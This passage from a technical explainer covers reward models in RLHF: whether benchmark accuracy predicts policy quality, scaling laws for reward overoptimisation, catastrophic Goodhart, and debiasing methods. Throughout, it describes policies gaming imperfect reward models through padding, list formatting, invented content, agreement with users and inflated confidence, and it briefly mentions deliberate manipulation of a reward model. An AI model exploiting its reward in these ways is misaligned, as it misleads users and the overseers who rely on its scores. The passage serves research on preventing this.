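Under this design, a fixed preference for one kind of answer does no better than guessing. A reward model that ignored the prompt and always ranked formal answers first would be right for one of the four prompts, or 25 per cent. The best of 24 reward models was Qwen3-235B, a large language model that ranked all four answers at once and picked the right one for 49.27 per cent of prompts. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model with a scalar head did so for 49.16 per cent.

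The Skywork model was right 70 per cent of the time when choosing between two answers. The Plackett–Luce calculation predicts that a model with that accuracy will pick the best of four answers 44 per cent of the time, so these low scores and the pairwise result largely measure the same ability, although Zhou and Li treat them as separate difficulties.

They also reworded each prompt twice and checked whether the reward model ranked the four answers in the same order for all three versions. The Skywork model did so 58 per cent of the time, and Qwen3-235B only 16 per cent. Consistent rankings aren't always accurate, however. Two implicit reward models were about as consistent as Skywork, at 56 and 59 per cent, but chose correctly between two answers only about 55 per cent of the time. A model whose ranking depends little on the stated preference is less likely to change that ranking when the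 wording changes.

RMGAP covers only part of the problem of new raters. Language models wrote its prompts and answers, and every prompt states the preference, which makes the task close to following instructions about style. Real users often don't state what they want. Frick and colleagues collected 16,038 comparisons from 6,120 such users on Chatbot Arena, in more than 121 languages. In their 2024 results, the best dedicated reward model agreed with 66.6 per cent of the votes, and GPT-4o with 67.7 per cent. Because these figures are averages over many people, a model could reach them while consistently mispredicting the preferences of a minority with different tastes.

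### Whether accuracy predicts a better policy

Frick and colleagues wanted a test that takes little compute and predicts how good a policy each reward model would produce. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, combines the Chatbot Arena votes with 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check. Each of these prompts has 32 answers from the same language model, so a reward model has to detect the kinds of mistakes that a single policy makes.

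To see which scores on the benchmark mattered, they used nine reward models to train nine policies from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the highest-scoring answer with a lower-ranked one, then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes between these policies and three unmodified Llama models without knowing which was which.

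The differences were fairly small. The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, so on the usual Elo scale people would prefer the best to the worst about 56 per cent of the time. The original Llama model scored 1178. Policies trained with four of the nine reward models scored slightly lower, though within the margin of error.

Accuracy on individual human comparisons predicted these results best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories, such as hard prompts or coding. This makes sense if a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. How well a reward model ranked 20 chatbots overall had almost no correlation with the performance of the policy it produced, and scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with that performance.

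These correlations are less certain than they look. With only nine policies, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, even before allowing for the many measures Frick and colleagues compared. They had also chosen popular models with high RewardBench scores, so those scores varied little, which limits what they could predict. The accuracy test, the final votes and most of the training prompts came from Chatbot Arena. A reward model fitted to Arena users' preferences will do well there, but it might not do as well with other people. Several members of the team had also helped to develop Athene, the family of reward models that produced the two best policies.

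Malik and colleagues ran a larger test with best-of-n. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected. Best-of-n is close to what RewardBench 2 measures, since both involve picking a good answer from a fixed set.

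PPO gave a different result. The team trained policies against 17 reward models, starting from Tulu 3, an open model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very inaccurate reward models produced worse policies. But reward models closely matched to the policy produced policies that averaged roughly 60, even though their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Training the same starting policy with DPO on the same preference data gave 60.3.

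Some of the most accurate reward models hardly improved the policy. These came from a different version of Llama than the Tulu policy, although both versions shared a base model. Performance also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used for PPO. Lowering the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't remove the effect of the different starting model, and other benchmarks didn't predict that effect either.

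This may help explain why the HelpSteer3 reward model worked so well for a policy built from the same Llama model. It also makes public leaderboards less useful. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model. Accuracy is useful for ruling out bad reward models, but these experiments give little support for using it to choose between two good ones.

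### How an accurate reward model can slow learning

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that, even with an accurate reward model, a policy learns slowly when its own answers all get nearly the same score.

A case with two answers shows how this works. Let p be the probability that the policy gives the better answer, let r₁ and r₂ be the scores of the better and worse answers, and ignore the KL penalty. The policy controls p through the log-odds z, so that p = σ(z). The slope of the expected reward V is then

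$$\frac{dV}{dz} = p(1-p)(r_1 - r_2) = \sqrt{p(1-p)} \times \text{standard deviation of the reward}$$

The slope is at most half the standard deviation. The table shows how many steps of size 1 the policy needs before it chooses the better answer 90 per cent of the time.

| Starting probability of the better answer | Scores | Reward variance | Initial slope | Steps to reach 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
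| 50 per cent | 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 13 |
| 50 per cent | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | About 660 |
| 1 per cent | 1 and 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | About 120 |

The reward model ranks the answers correctly in every row. Learning is slow in the second row because the scores are close together, and in the third because the policy rarely gives the better answer. The paper's lower bound on how fast an answer's probability grows reflects both causes. Its first term multiplies the square of the answer's current probability by how far the answer's reward exceeds the average. If an answer is half as likely, that term is a quarter as large.

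GRPO's division by the standard deviation would largely fix the problem in the second row but not the one in the third. If the policy gives the better answer 1 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of groups of eight samples won't contain it, so all the answers in those groups get the same score.

With three answers, a less accurate reward model can even improve the policy faster. Suppose the policy is equally likely to give answers with true quality 1, 0.9 and 0. One reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, which is the correct order. Another scores them 0.9, 1 and 0, getting one of the three pairs wrong. At the start of training, the second model raises true quality about 60 times as fast because it scores the bad answer far below the other two. With enough training, the policy would settle on the slightly worse answer under the second model and the best answer under the first.

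This variance depends on the policy, so a fixed benchmark can't measure it. The same reward model may give widely varying scores to one policy's answers and nearly identical scores to another's. Developers can measure the variance without human labels by sampling several answers to each prompt from their own policy and scoring them. Doing this for the mismatched reward models of Malik and colleagues would show whether low variance caused their poor results. High variance alone isn't enough for good training, because errors also spread the scores out. A reward model that gives much higher scores to worse answers will quickly train the policy to produce them.

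## What happens when a policy optimises a fixed reward model

Optimisation makes high-scoring answers more common, so a reward model does the most harm when it overrates bad answers. How well the KL penalty limits this harm depends on how rare and how overrated the bad answers are, and on how hard the developers optimise.

### The policy that maximises the penalised score

For a single prompt, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is the starting policy reweighted by e^(r/β), as given earlier:

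$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To see why, solve this for the score, as in the derivation of DPO, and substitute the result into the objective J. The starting policy π₀ then cancels:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so only π* reaches the maximum.

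Suppose the starting policy can write only three summaries of the Reddit post about the first date. Two are the thin and full ones compared earlier. The third has an invented happy ending to a date that hasn't happened yet. The reward model was trained on no summaries like this, and it gives the third summary the highest score.

| Summary | Starting probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
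| Thin | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Full | 29.99% | 1 | 1 |
| Invented ending | 0.01% | −1 | 2 |

The next table shows the optimal policy as the penalty coefficient β falls.

| β | Thin | Full | Invented ending | KL divergence (nats) | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 70% | 30% | 0.01% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 46% | 54% | 0.05% | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 76% | 0.2% | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
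| 0.2 | 1.5% | 94% | 4.6% | 1.3 | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | Under 0.01% | 12% | 88% | 7.9 | 1.88 | −0.76 |
| 0.05 | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | Over 99.9% | 9.2 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

The average score rises in every row. True quality rises at first, because the reward model scores the two common summaries correctly, but then collapses. The invented ending becomes more likely than the full summary at β = 0.125, which is its lead in score (1 point) divided by the logarithm of how many times rarer it was at the start. Rarity therefore gives little protection. If the starting policy wrote the invented ending once in 100 million attempts instead of once in 10,000, it would still overtake the full summary at β = 0.058.

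Testing the reward model on the starting policy's summaries would probably miss the problem. The average error across them is only 0.0003 points, and a sample of 1,000 has a 90 per cent chance of containing no invented endings. Yet at β = 0.1, the policy's true quality is 1.76 points lower than it would have been with correct scores, a shortfall called the policy's regret.

In their theoretical model, Higuchi and colleagues prove that the loss in true reward caused by errors in the fitted reward model is at most

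$$\frac{2M}{\beta} \times D \times \text{error}$$

where M is the largest size of the true reward in the region they consider. They measure the error on data reweighted towards high rewards, and D is larger when those data poorly cover the policies between the ideal one and the learned one. Halving β doubles the first factor and may also increase D. They suggest choosing the β closest to the intended one for which this bound stays tolerable. Developers can't calculate the bound for a real language model, though, because M and D depend on the unknown true reward.

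### Measuring the decline with a simulated judge

Measuring true quality throughout a training run would take a very large number of human judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model in place of people. Their gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human comparisons. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. The team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation.

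They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

The paper gives the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, it chose "A sponge". From 100, it chose one about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000, it chose one about a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Scores for individual questions are much more erratic than the average over many questions.

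The gold reward model therefore scored the pothole slightly higher than the sponge, which few people would do. If a policy learned to exploit the gold reward model's mistakes, that would register as an improvement in this experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another in ways that make a simulation a poor guide to human judgement.

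### The two laws

Gao and colleagues express the gold score in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. A calculation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* helps to explain why the square root is useful. If the quality of the starting policy's answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K). The maximum improvement is therefore two standard deviations at 2 nats and four standard deviations at 8 nats.

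This limit applies even to a perfect reward model. With an imperfect one, Gao and colleagues found that these two curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

The αs and βs are coefficients fitted to the results, and these βs are unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. The starting policy's average score is set to zero, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold score.

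With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the reinforcement learning law gives the following gold scores.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 80 | 8.9 | 1.11 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

The curve peaks where its slope, α − β − β log d, is zero. This gives log d = 1.5, so the peak is at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and its height is 1.8. The policy gets 85 per cent of the possible improvement in the first 5 nats. Stopping at a quarter of the ideal KL divergence therefore loses only 15 per cent of the peak score, while continuing to four times the ideal loses nearly 40 per cent.

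Gao and colleagues tested the best-of-n law more stringently than the reinforcement learning law. They chose the best-of-n law's form using samples of up to 1,000 answers (about 6 nats) before trying up to 60,000 answers (about 10 nats), and it predicted the new results well. They kept the reinforcement learning law even though it is wrong near the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite, because the alternatives they tried either extrapolated less well or needed an additional coefficient.

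KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing best-of-n with PPO. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly with n. In PPO without a penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. PPO's gold score peaked and then declined at much higher KL divergences. Part of the reason may be that a policy can change its wording in ways that increase the KL divergence but affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

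### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models allowed more useful optimisation. In the reinforcement learning runs, α could be the same for all proxy sizes, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. In the example above, lowering β from 0.4 to just 0.3 raises the peak gold score from 1.8 to 3.1 and moves the peak from 20 nats to about 106.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but the coefficients varied less regularly with the number of comparisons than with proxy size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than guessing. Averaged over several sizes, training once on 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. The proxies lacked examples rather than training steps, since training four times on the same 2,000 lowered the loss only to 0.684, while training once on 8,000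 lowered it to 0.655.

The threshold of 2,000 may not apply elsewhere. Larger proxies didn't need noticeably less data than smaller ones to pass it. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues suspect it may be specific to their set-up. They also found weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss with a larger model or more data.

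Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the reward model's weaknesses much sooner. It started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The comparison covered only two sizes, both small by present standards, so it is weak evidence about much stronger policies.

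In runs where the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at any given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence, so its effect on the gold score was the same as that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings. PPO also slows the policy's movement by limiting the size of each update, and these limits seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty. The researchers couldn't explain this difference.

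### Noise and unfamiliar answers

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects to distinguish reasons why this happens to reward models.

In regressional Goodhart, the score is true quality plus random noise. Choosing the answers with the highest scores partly selects for lucky noise, so their true quality is lower than their scores suggest. If quality and noise are independent and both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

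$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If quality and noise have equal variances, an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1. Expected quality always increases with the score, so this kind of noise makes optimisation less efficient but can't make the gold score fall.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from, where the relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Suppose the training comparisons contained answers of up to 300 words, and the longer answer was always better. A reward model that learned to reward length would still do so at 2,000 words, long after the extra text had stopped helping. Gao and colleagues report seeing optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

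Even among familiar answers, a reward model may learn to reward length itself, because informative answers tend to be longer. The policy can then add words without adding information. This is causal Goodhart, and in these experiments its effect would look much like that of noise. The classification also includes adversarial Goodhart, where a policy deliberately manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to do this and warned that their laws might fail for policies that could.

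"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the decline in the gold score, and so most of the β term, to extremal Goodhart, and the difference between the initial slopes of the proxy and gold scores to regressional Goodhart. These explanations seem plausible, but they are interpretations of the curves' shapes, and the two causes were not measured separately. The noise in regressional Goodhart is the proxy's imperfect fit to the gold reward model's labels, not labelling mistakes, because the gold model labelled every pair consistently.

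More comparisons between ordinary answers can reduce the noise, but correcting the error at 2,000 words requires comparisons that include very long answers.

Bai and colleagues looked for overoptimisation using human labels. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimised policies against one model and used the other to check the results. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the model being optimised gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust.

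This test needs no new labels and can reveal errors specific to one half of the data, but not errors that both reward models share. For example, if labellers in both halves tended to prefer longer answers, both scores would rise as the policy became more verbose. A growing gap between the scores is therefore good evidence of overoptimisation, but close agreement is only weak evidence that the policy is improving.

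### When the KL penalty gives no protection

The penalty discourages a policy from often giving answers that are rare under the starting policy. But if some of those answers have enormous scores, the policy can raise its average score a lot by giving them only occasionally. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on how quickly higher scores become rarer under the starting policy.

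In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability of exceeding a value t falls at least exponentially as t grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it falls more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are a common example, and a few extreme days can matter more than years of ordinary ones.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. To construct it, choose a high threshold t and make answers that score above t occur with probability c/t. Each of them scores more than t, so together they raise the average by about c or more. If their original probability was q, the KL divergence is roughly

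$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{q}$$

The table shows the exact KL divergence for c = 1, when q is 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) and when it is e⁻ᵗ (light-tailed).

| Threshold t | New share of answers above it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 1.00 nats |

In both rows the average score rises by at least one point. With the heavy tail, the KL divergence falls almost to zero as the threshold rises. With the exponential tail it stays near 1 nat, and with a normal distribution it would keep growing.

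The second policy behaves like the starting policy 9,999 times out of 10,000 and otherwise gives an answer with an extremely high score. If the extreme scores are errors, its average reward is higher but its true quality is about the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. A heavy-tailed reward also makes the sum Z in the formula for the optimal policy infinite for every value of β, so the objective has no maximum, however strong the penalty.

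The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a penalty would more probably increase both the reward and the KL divergence, so real quality could still improve. They are more worried about holding the KL divergence at a fixed value, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some experiments. Once the policy reaches that value, it can raise the reward without increasing the KL divergence by making a rare exploit more extreme, and it may sacrifice ordinary quality to do so.

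Two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion, were tested to see whether real reward models have heavy-tailed scores. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model roughly followed a normal distribution. The smaller model's scores for random sequences of tokens did too, but Starling's scores for such sequences were harder to classify.

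They also used a search algorithm to look for sequences that Starling scores very highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's texts, but the Llama model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the Llama model, and its average score would be only about 0.02 points higher. This is reassuring about Starling, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and a light-tailed score doesn't strictly prove that the errors are light-tailed.

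Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then lowering β raises true quality without limit. This didn't happen in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that errors and quality are related in practice, so the answers with the largest errors tend to be bad, but they can't exclude heavier tails in OpenAI's reward models.

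One of their examples shows how much independence matters. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but its scores for mediocre answers, with quality between −1 and 1, have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so the reward model looks unbiased. But a score above 6 is about a million times likelier to come from a mediocre answer with a lucky error than from a truly excellent one. As the required score rises, the average quality of the answers that reach it never goes above about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but selection still favours the better mediocre answers, so it should be 1.)

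### The same decline without a separate reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether overoptimisation also occurs with DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model to score new answers. The experiments trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. These two methods change the loss on the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards. IPO penalises any departure from a fixed gap, while SLiC stops widening the gap once it reaches a fixed size.

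They trained each model with seven values of the penalty coefficient β and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With a weak penalty, models often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse, before they had seen any comparison twice. IPO was less prone to this decline than the other two methods, and the largest IPO model showed little or none.

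Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But the form of their best-of-n law, a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The experiment therefore confirms that win rates rise and then fall, but doesn't favour either law.

Policy size mattered much more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model reached high KL divergences and declined almost at once, while the largest declined less. The two results are consistent because the policy in DPO also supplies the implicit reward, so a larger policy means a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstand more optimisation.

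Smaller models' implicit rewards also correlated more strongly with summary length. But adding a length correction to the training objective didn't prevent the decline and may have worsened it, so length wasn't the only feature the models exploited.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to answers that are missing from the comparison data. Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to give answers A and B, and the data contain two comparisons between them, one won by A and the other by B. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between their probabilities, so it is lowest whenever the two are equally likely. The loss is therefore the same for a policy that gives each answer half the time as for one that gives A and B a tiny, equal probability and puts the rest on answer C, which does not appear in the data.

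Training did go wrong in this way when a small network was trained on a single comparison between two short sequences of actions. All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data, while the probability of the sequences in the comparison fell. A separate reward model would at least score C by its resemblance to other answers, though that score might be wrong.

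### How much a given number of comparisons can buy

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes the law for data that Gao and colleagues didn't find. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K nats, the greatest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The K part is the limit given earlier. The log M part comes from a simple model in which each answer's quality is an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and only some fraction p of those suit any particular prompt. The reward model has no information about the rest, so a policy can at most pick the best of about 2pM answers. The expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution grows only as √(2 log N).

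The paper tested the data part of this law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The proxies learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and each picked the answer it scored highest from up to 8,192 for each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the highest gold score reached. Log M explained 99.0 per cent, which wasn't statistically distinguishable, but √log M fitted the results for the larger proxies better. The pattern was the same when the researchers reweighted the 8,192 answers by e^(score/β), which imitates the optimal policy for the penalised objective.

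If the law holds, returns to data diminish quickly. Increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million would allow only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation, and if the peak gain is proportional to √log M, it would rise by about 9 per cent. Developers who collect more data should loosen the limit on KL divergence only slightly, because loosening it faster than log M grows risks overoptimisation.

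The experiments don't establish this rule for practical training. They used no human labels and trained no policies, and choosing from 8,192 answers corresponds to only 8 nats, well below what PPO can reach. Each prompt always had 300 comparisons, so adding comparisons meant adding prompts, from 2 up to 1,000. The results may mostly measure the value of more varied prompts. The theory also assumes that comparing two answers gives no information about any third answer. A real reward model learns features that many answers share, so better generalisation could reduce the number of comparisons needed.

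## Training a reward model that is harder to exploit

Developers can remove some exploits before policy optimisation starts by changing the comparisons, the loss or the number of reward models. They usually target features, such as length, that accompany good answers in the training data but that a policy can add without improving its answers.

### How a correlation becomes an exploit

Suppose labellers preferred the longer of two summaries 70 per cent of the time, usually because it covered more of the post. A reward model whose only input was which summary was longer would minimise the Bradley–Terry loss by scoring the longer one 0.85 higher, the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3. It would add the same 0.85 when the extra length was repetition. If a padded summary and a concise one are equally likely under the starting policy, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 produces the padded one more than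 20 million times as often. Real reward models also use other features, so length usually adds less than this to the score, but the policy can gain whatever it does add on every prompt.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on people's comparisons, including comparisons of Reddit summaries, and then optimised policies against them. The preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but optimisation roughly doubled the length of the policy's summaries. It also doubled the amount of text the summaries shared with the original post, another feature that labellers had favoured only slightly.

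Formatting changed even more. In the helpfulness comparisons of Bai and colleagues, about 8 per cent of answers were lists, but after optimisation about half of the policy's answers were. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so list formatting alone didn't predict which answer people preferred. The reward models may have linked lists to some other quality, such as being well organised, or inherited a preference for lists from pretraining. Balancing lists between preferred and rejected answers wouldn't have prevented this exploit, because they already were balanced.

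The direction of the bias depends on what the labels measure. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded only factual consistency with a news article, the policy's summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary that makes few claims is less likely to contradict the article.

Agreement with the user can work in the same way. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) groups it with length and formatting as surface features that gain weight when a single score has to represent many standards.

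Agreement and length are also related. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) examined 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. This finding is about what language models write, not what reward models prefer, but it suggests that discouraging long answers could also encourage agreement.

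### Breaking the correlation in the comparisons

Robust reward model training (RRM) adds comparisons between an answer to the prompt and a random answer to a different prompt. The on-topic answer is better, but it is about as likely to be shorter as longer. Adding as many of these pairs as there were original comparisons lowers the longer answer's overall win rate from 70 to 60 per cent. For a reward model whose only input is length, this cuts the extra reward for the longer answer from 0.85 to 0.41. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found RRM effective.

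The benefit is smaller for a model that easily recognises off-topic answers, because it already gets the added pairs right. Their gradients are therefore small and do little to reduce its reliance on length. Pairs of on-topic answers help more, such as a short accurate summary preferred over a long padded one, or an answer and a reformatted version of it labelled as a tie. But such pairs only help with biases that the developer has thought of.

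Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, instead change how much attention each existing comparison gets. They split the score gap between two answers into two parts:

$$\Delta r(x, y_w, y_l) = \Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_w, y_l) + \Delta r_{\text{prompt}}(x, y_w, y_l)$$

The prompt-free part reflects which answer the reward model would score higher without the prompt, and the prompt-related part is what the prompt adds. Suppose the reward model scores the fuller summary of the first-date post 0.8 above the thinner one, and 0.7 of that 0.8 is prompt-free. Nearly all of the gap would remain if the two summaries were paired with a different post.

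Now suppose another prompt asks for a single sentence, and the labeller prefers the shorter answer. The prompt-free gap might be −0.7, because the model gives longer answers higher scores, and the prompt-related gap +0.3. The model then wrongly scores the longer answer 0.4 higher. Training prioritises comparisons with a low prompt-free gap, so it concentrates on the second comparison, which the model can only get right by using the prompt.

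To test the method, Mao and colleagues built a dataset in which the longer answer won 80 per cent of the comparisons. A reward model that scored answers only by length would get the other 20 per cent wrong. Those pairs have the smallest prompt-free gaps, so the method trains on them first. They report that the method removes existing bias, whereas ordinary Bradley–Terry training does not.

However, if a labeller picks a worthless answer by mistake, a good reward model will also give that pair a negative prompt-free gap, and the method will prioritise the mislabelled pair. The method therefore seems best suited to data with strong biases and fairly careful labels.

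### Removing a named bias from the score

If developers know which feature the policy is exploiting, they can try to remove it from the score. ODIN (Chen et al., 2024) trains a reward model with two output heads, one for features related to length and one for the rest of the preference, so developers can optimise the policy against the second head alone. A simpler option is to subtract a penalty for every token.

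Lamparth and colleagues tested the simple penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times. The table compares the runs without a penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
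| Average length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the policy stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty worked as intended, but the policy also became more confident and much less accurate on trivia questions. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the starting policy's level, so the penalty caused both changes. The policy's accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and its tendency to give in to the user didn't change by a statistically significant amount.

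Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that optimisation moved from length to confidence, which reward models also tend to score highly. A simpler possible explanation is that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it regardless of how the reward model scores confidence. The experiment shows a harmful side effect but doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

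Ordinary tests of a reward model can miss such effects. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published calibration method that estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts that effect. Across a pool of answers to many prompts, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 for five reward models. But policy optimisation compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the calibrated models were biased by length. On general requests, the four strongest models scored shorter answers higher, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before calibration. On school mathematics problems, all five scored longer answers higher. Best-of-n accuracy in mathematics fell by 3.6 points with one of the reward models.

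They also prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every test answer is known. In the proof, they hold the reward model, the correction and the test set fixed and vary only the starting policy. Depending on that policy, the correction improves true quality, improves it while making another bias worse, moves the bias elsewhere, or removes something useful. This agrees with Malik and colleagues' finding that the match between policy and reward model can matter more than benchmark accuracy.

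Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published debiasing works and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, though for two of them the evidence came from the review's own re-tests. Another 12 reported better policies but didn't track the other biases, and the remaining 13 didn't measure the optimised policy's true quality. The review's standard for success is strict, because it allows no change in any other superficial feature. Developers who only want a better policy would presumably accept slightly more confident answers in return for a large gain in quality, but they would have to measure both.

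### Limiting what the score can use

Other methods don't need a list of biases. *InfoRM* (2024) puts an information bottleneck between the network and the score. The network compresses each prompt and answer into a representation Z, with some randomness added, and computes the score from Z alone. Training maximises

$$I(Z; \text{label}) - \gamma\, I(Z; \text{text})$$

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells us about another, and γ sets the strength of the compression. Details of the text that don't help to predict the label are costly to keep, so training tends to drop them.

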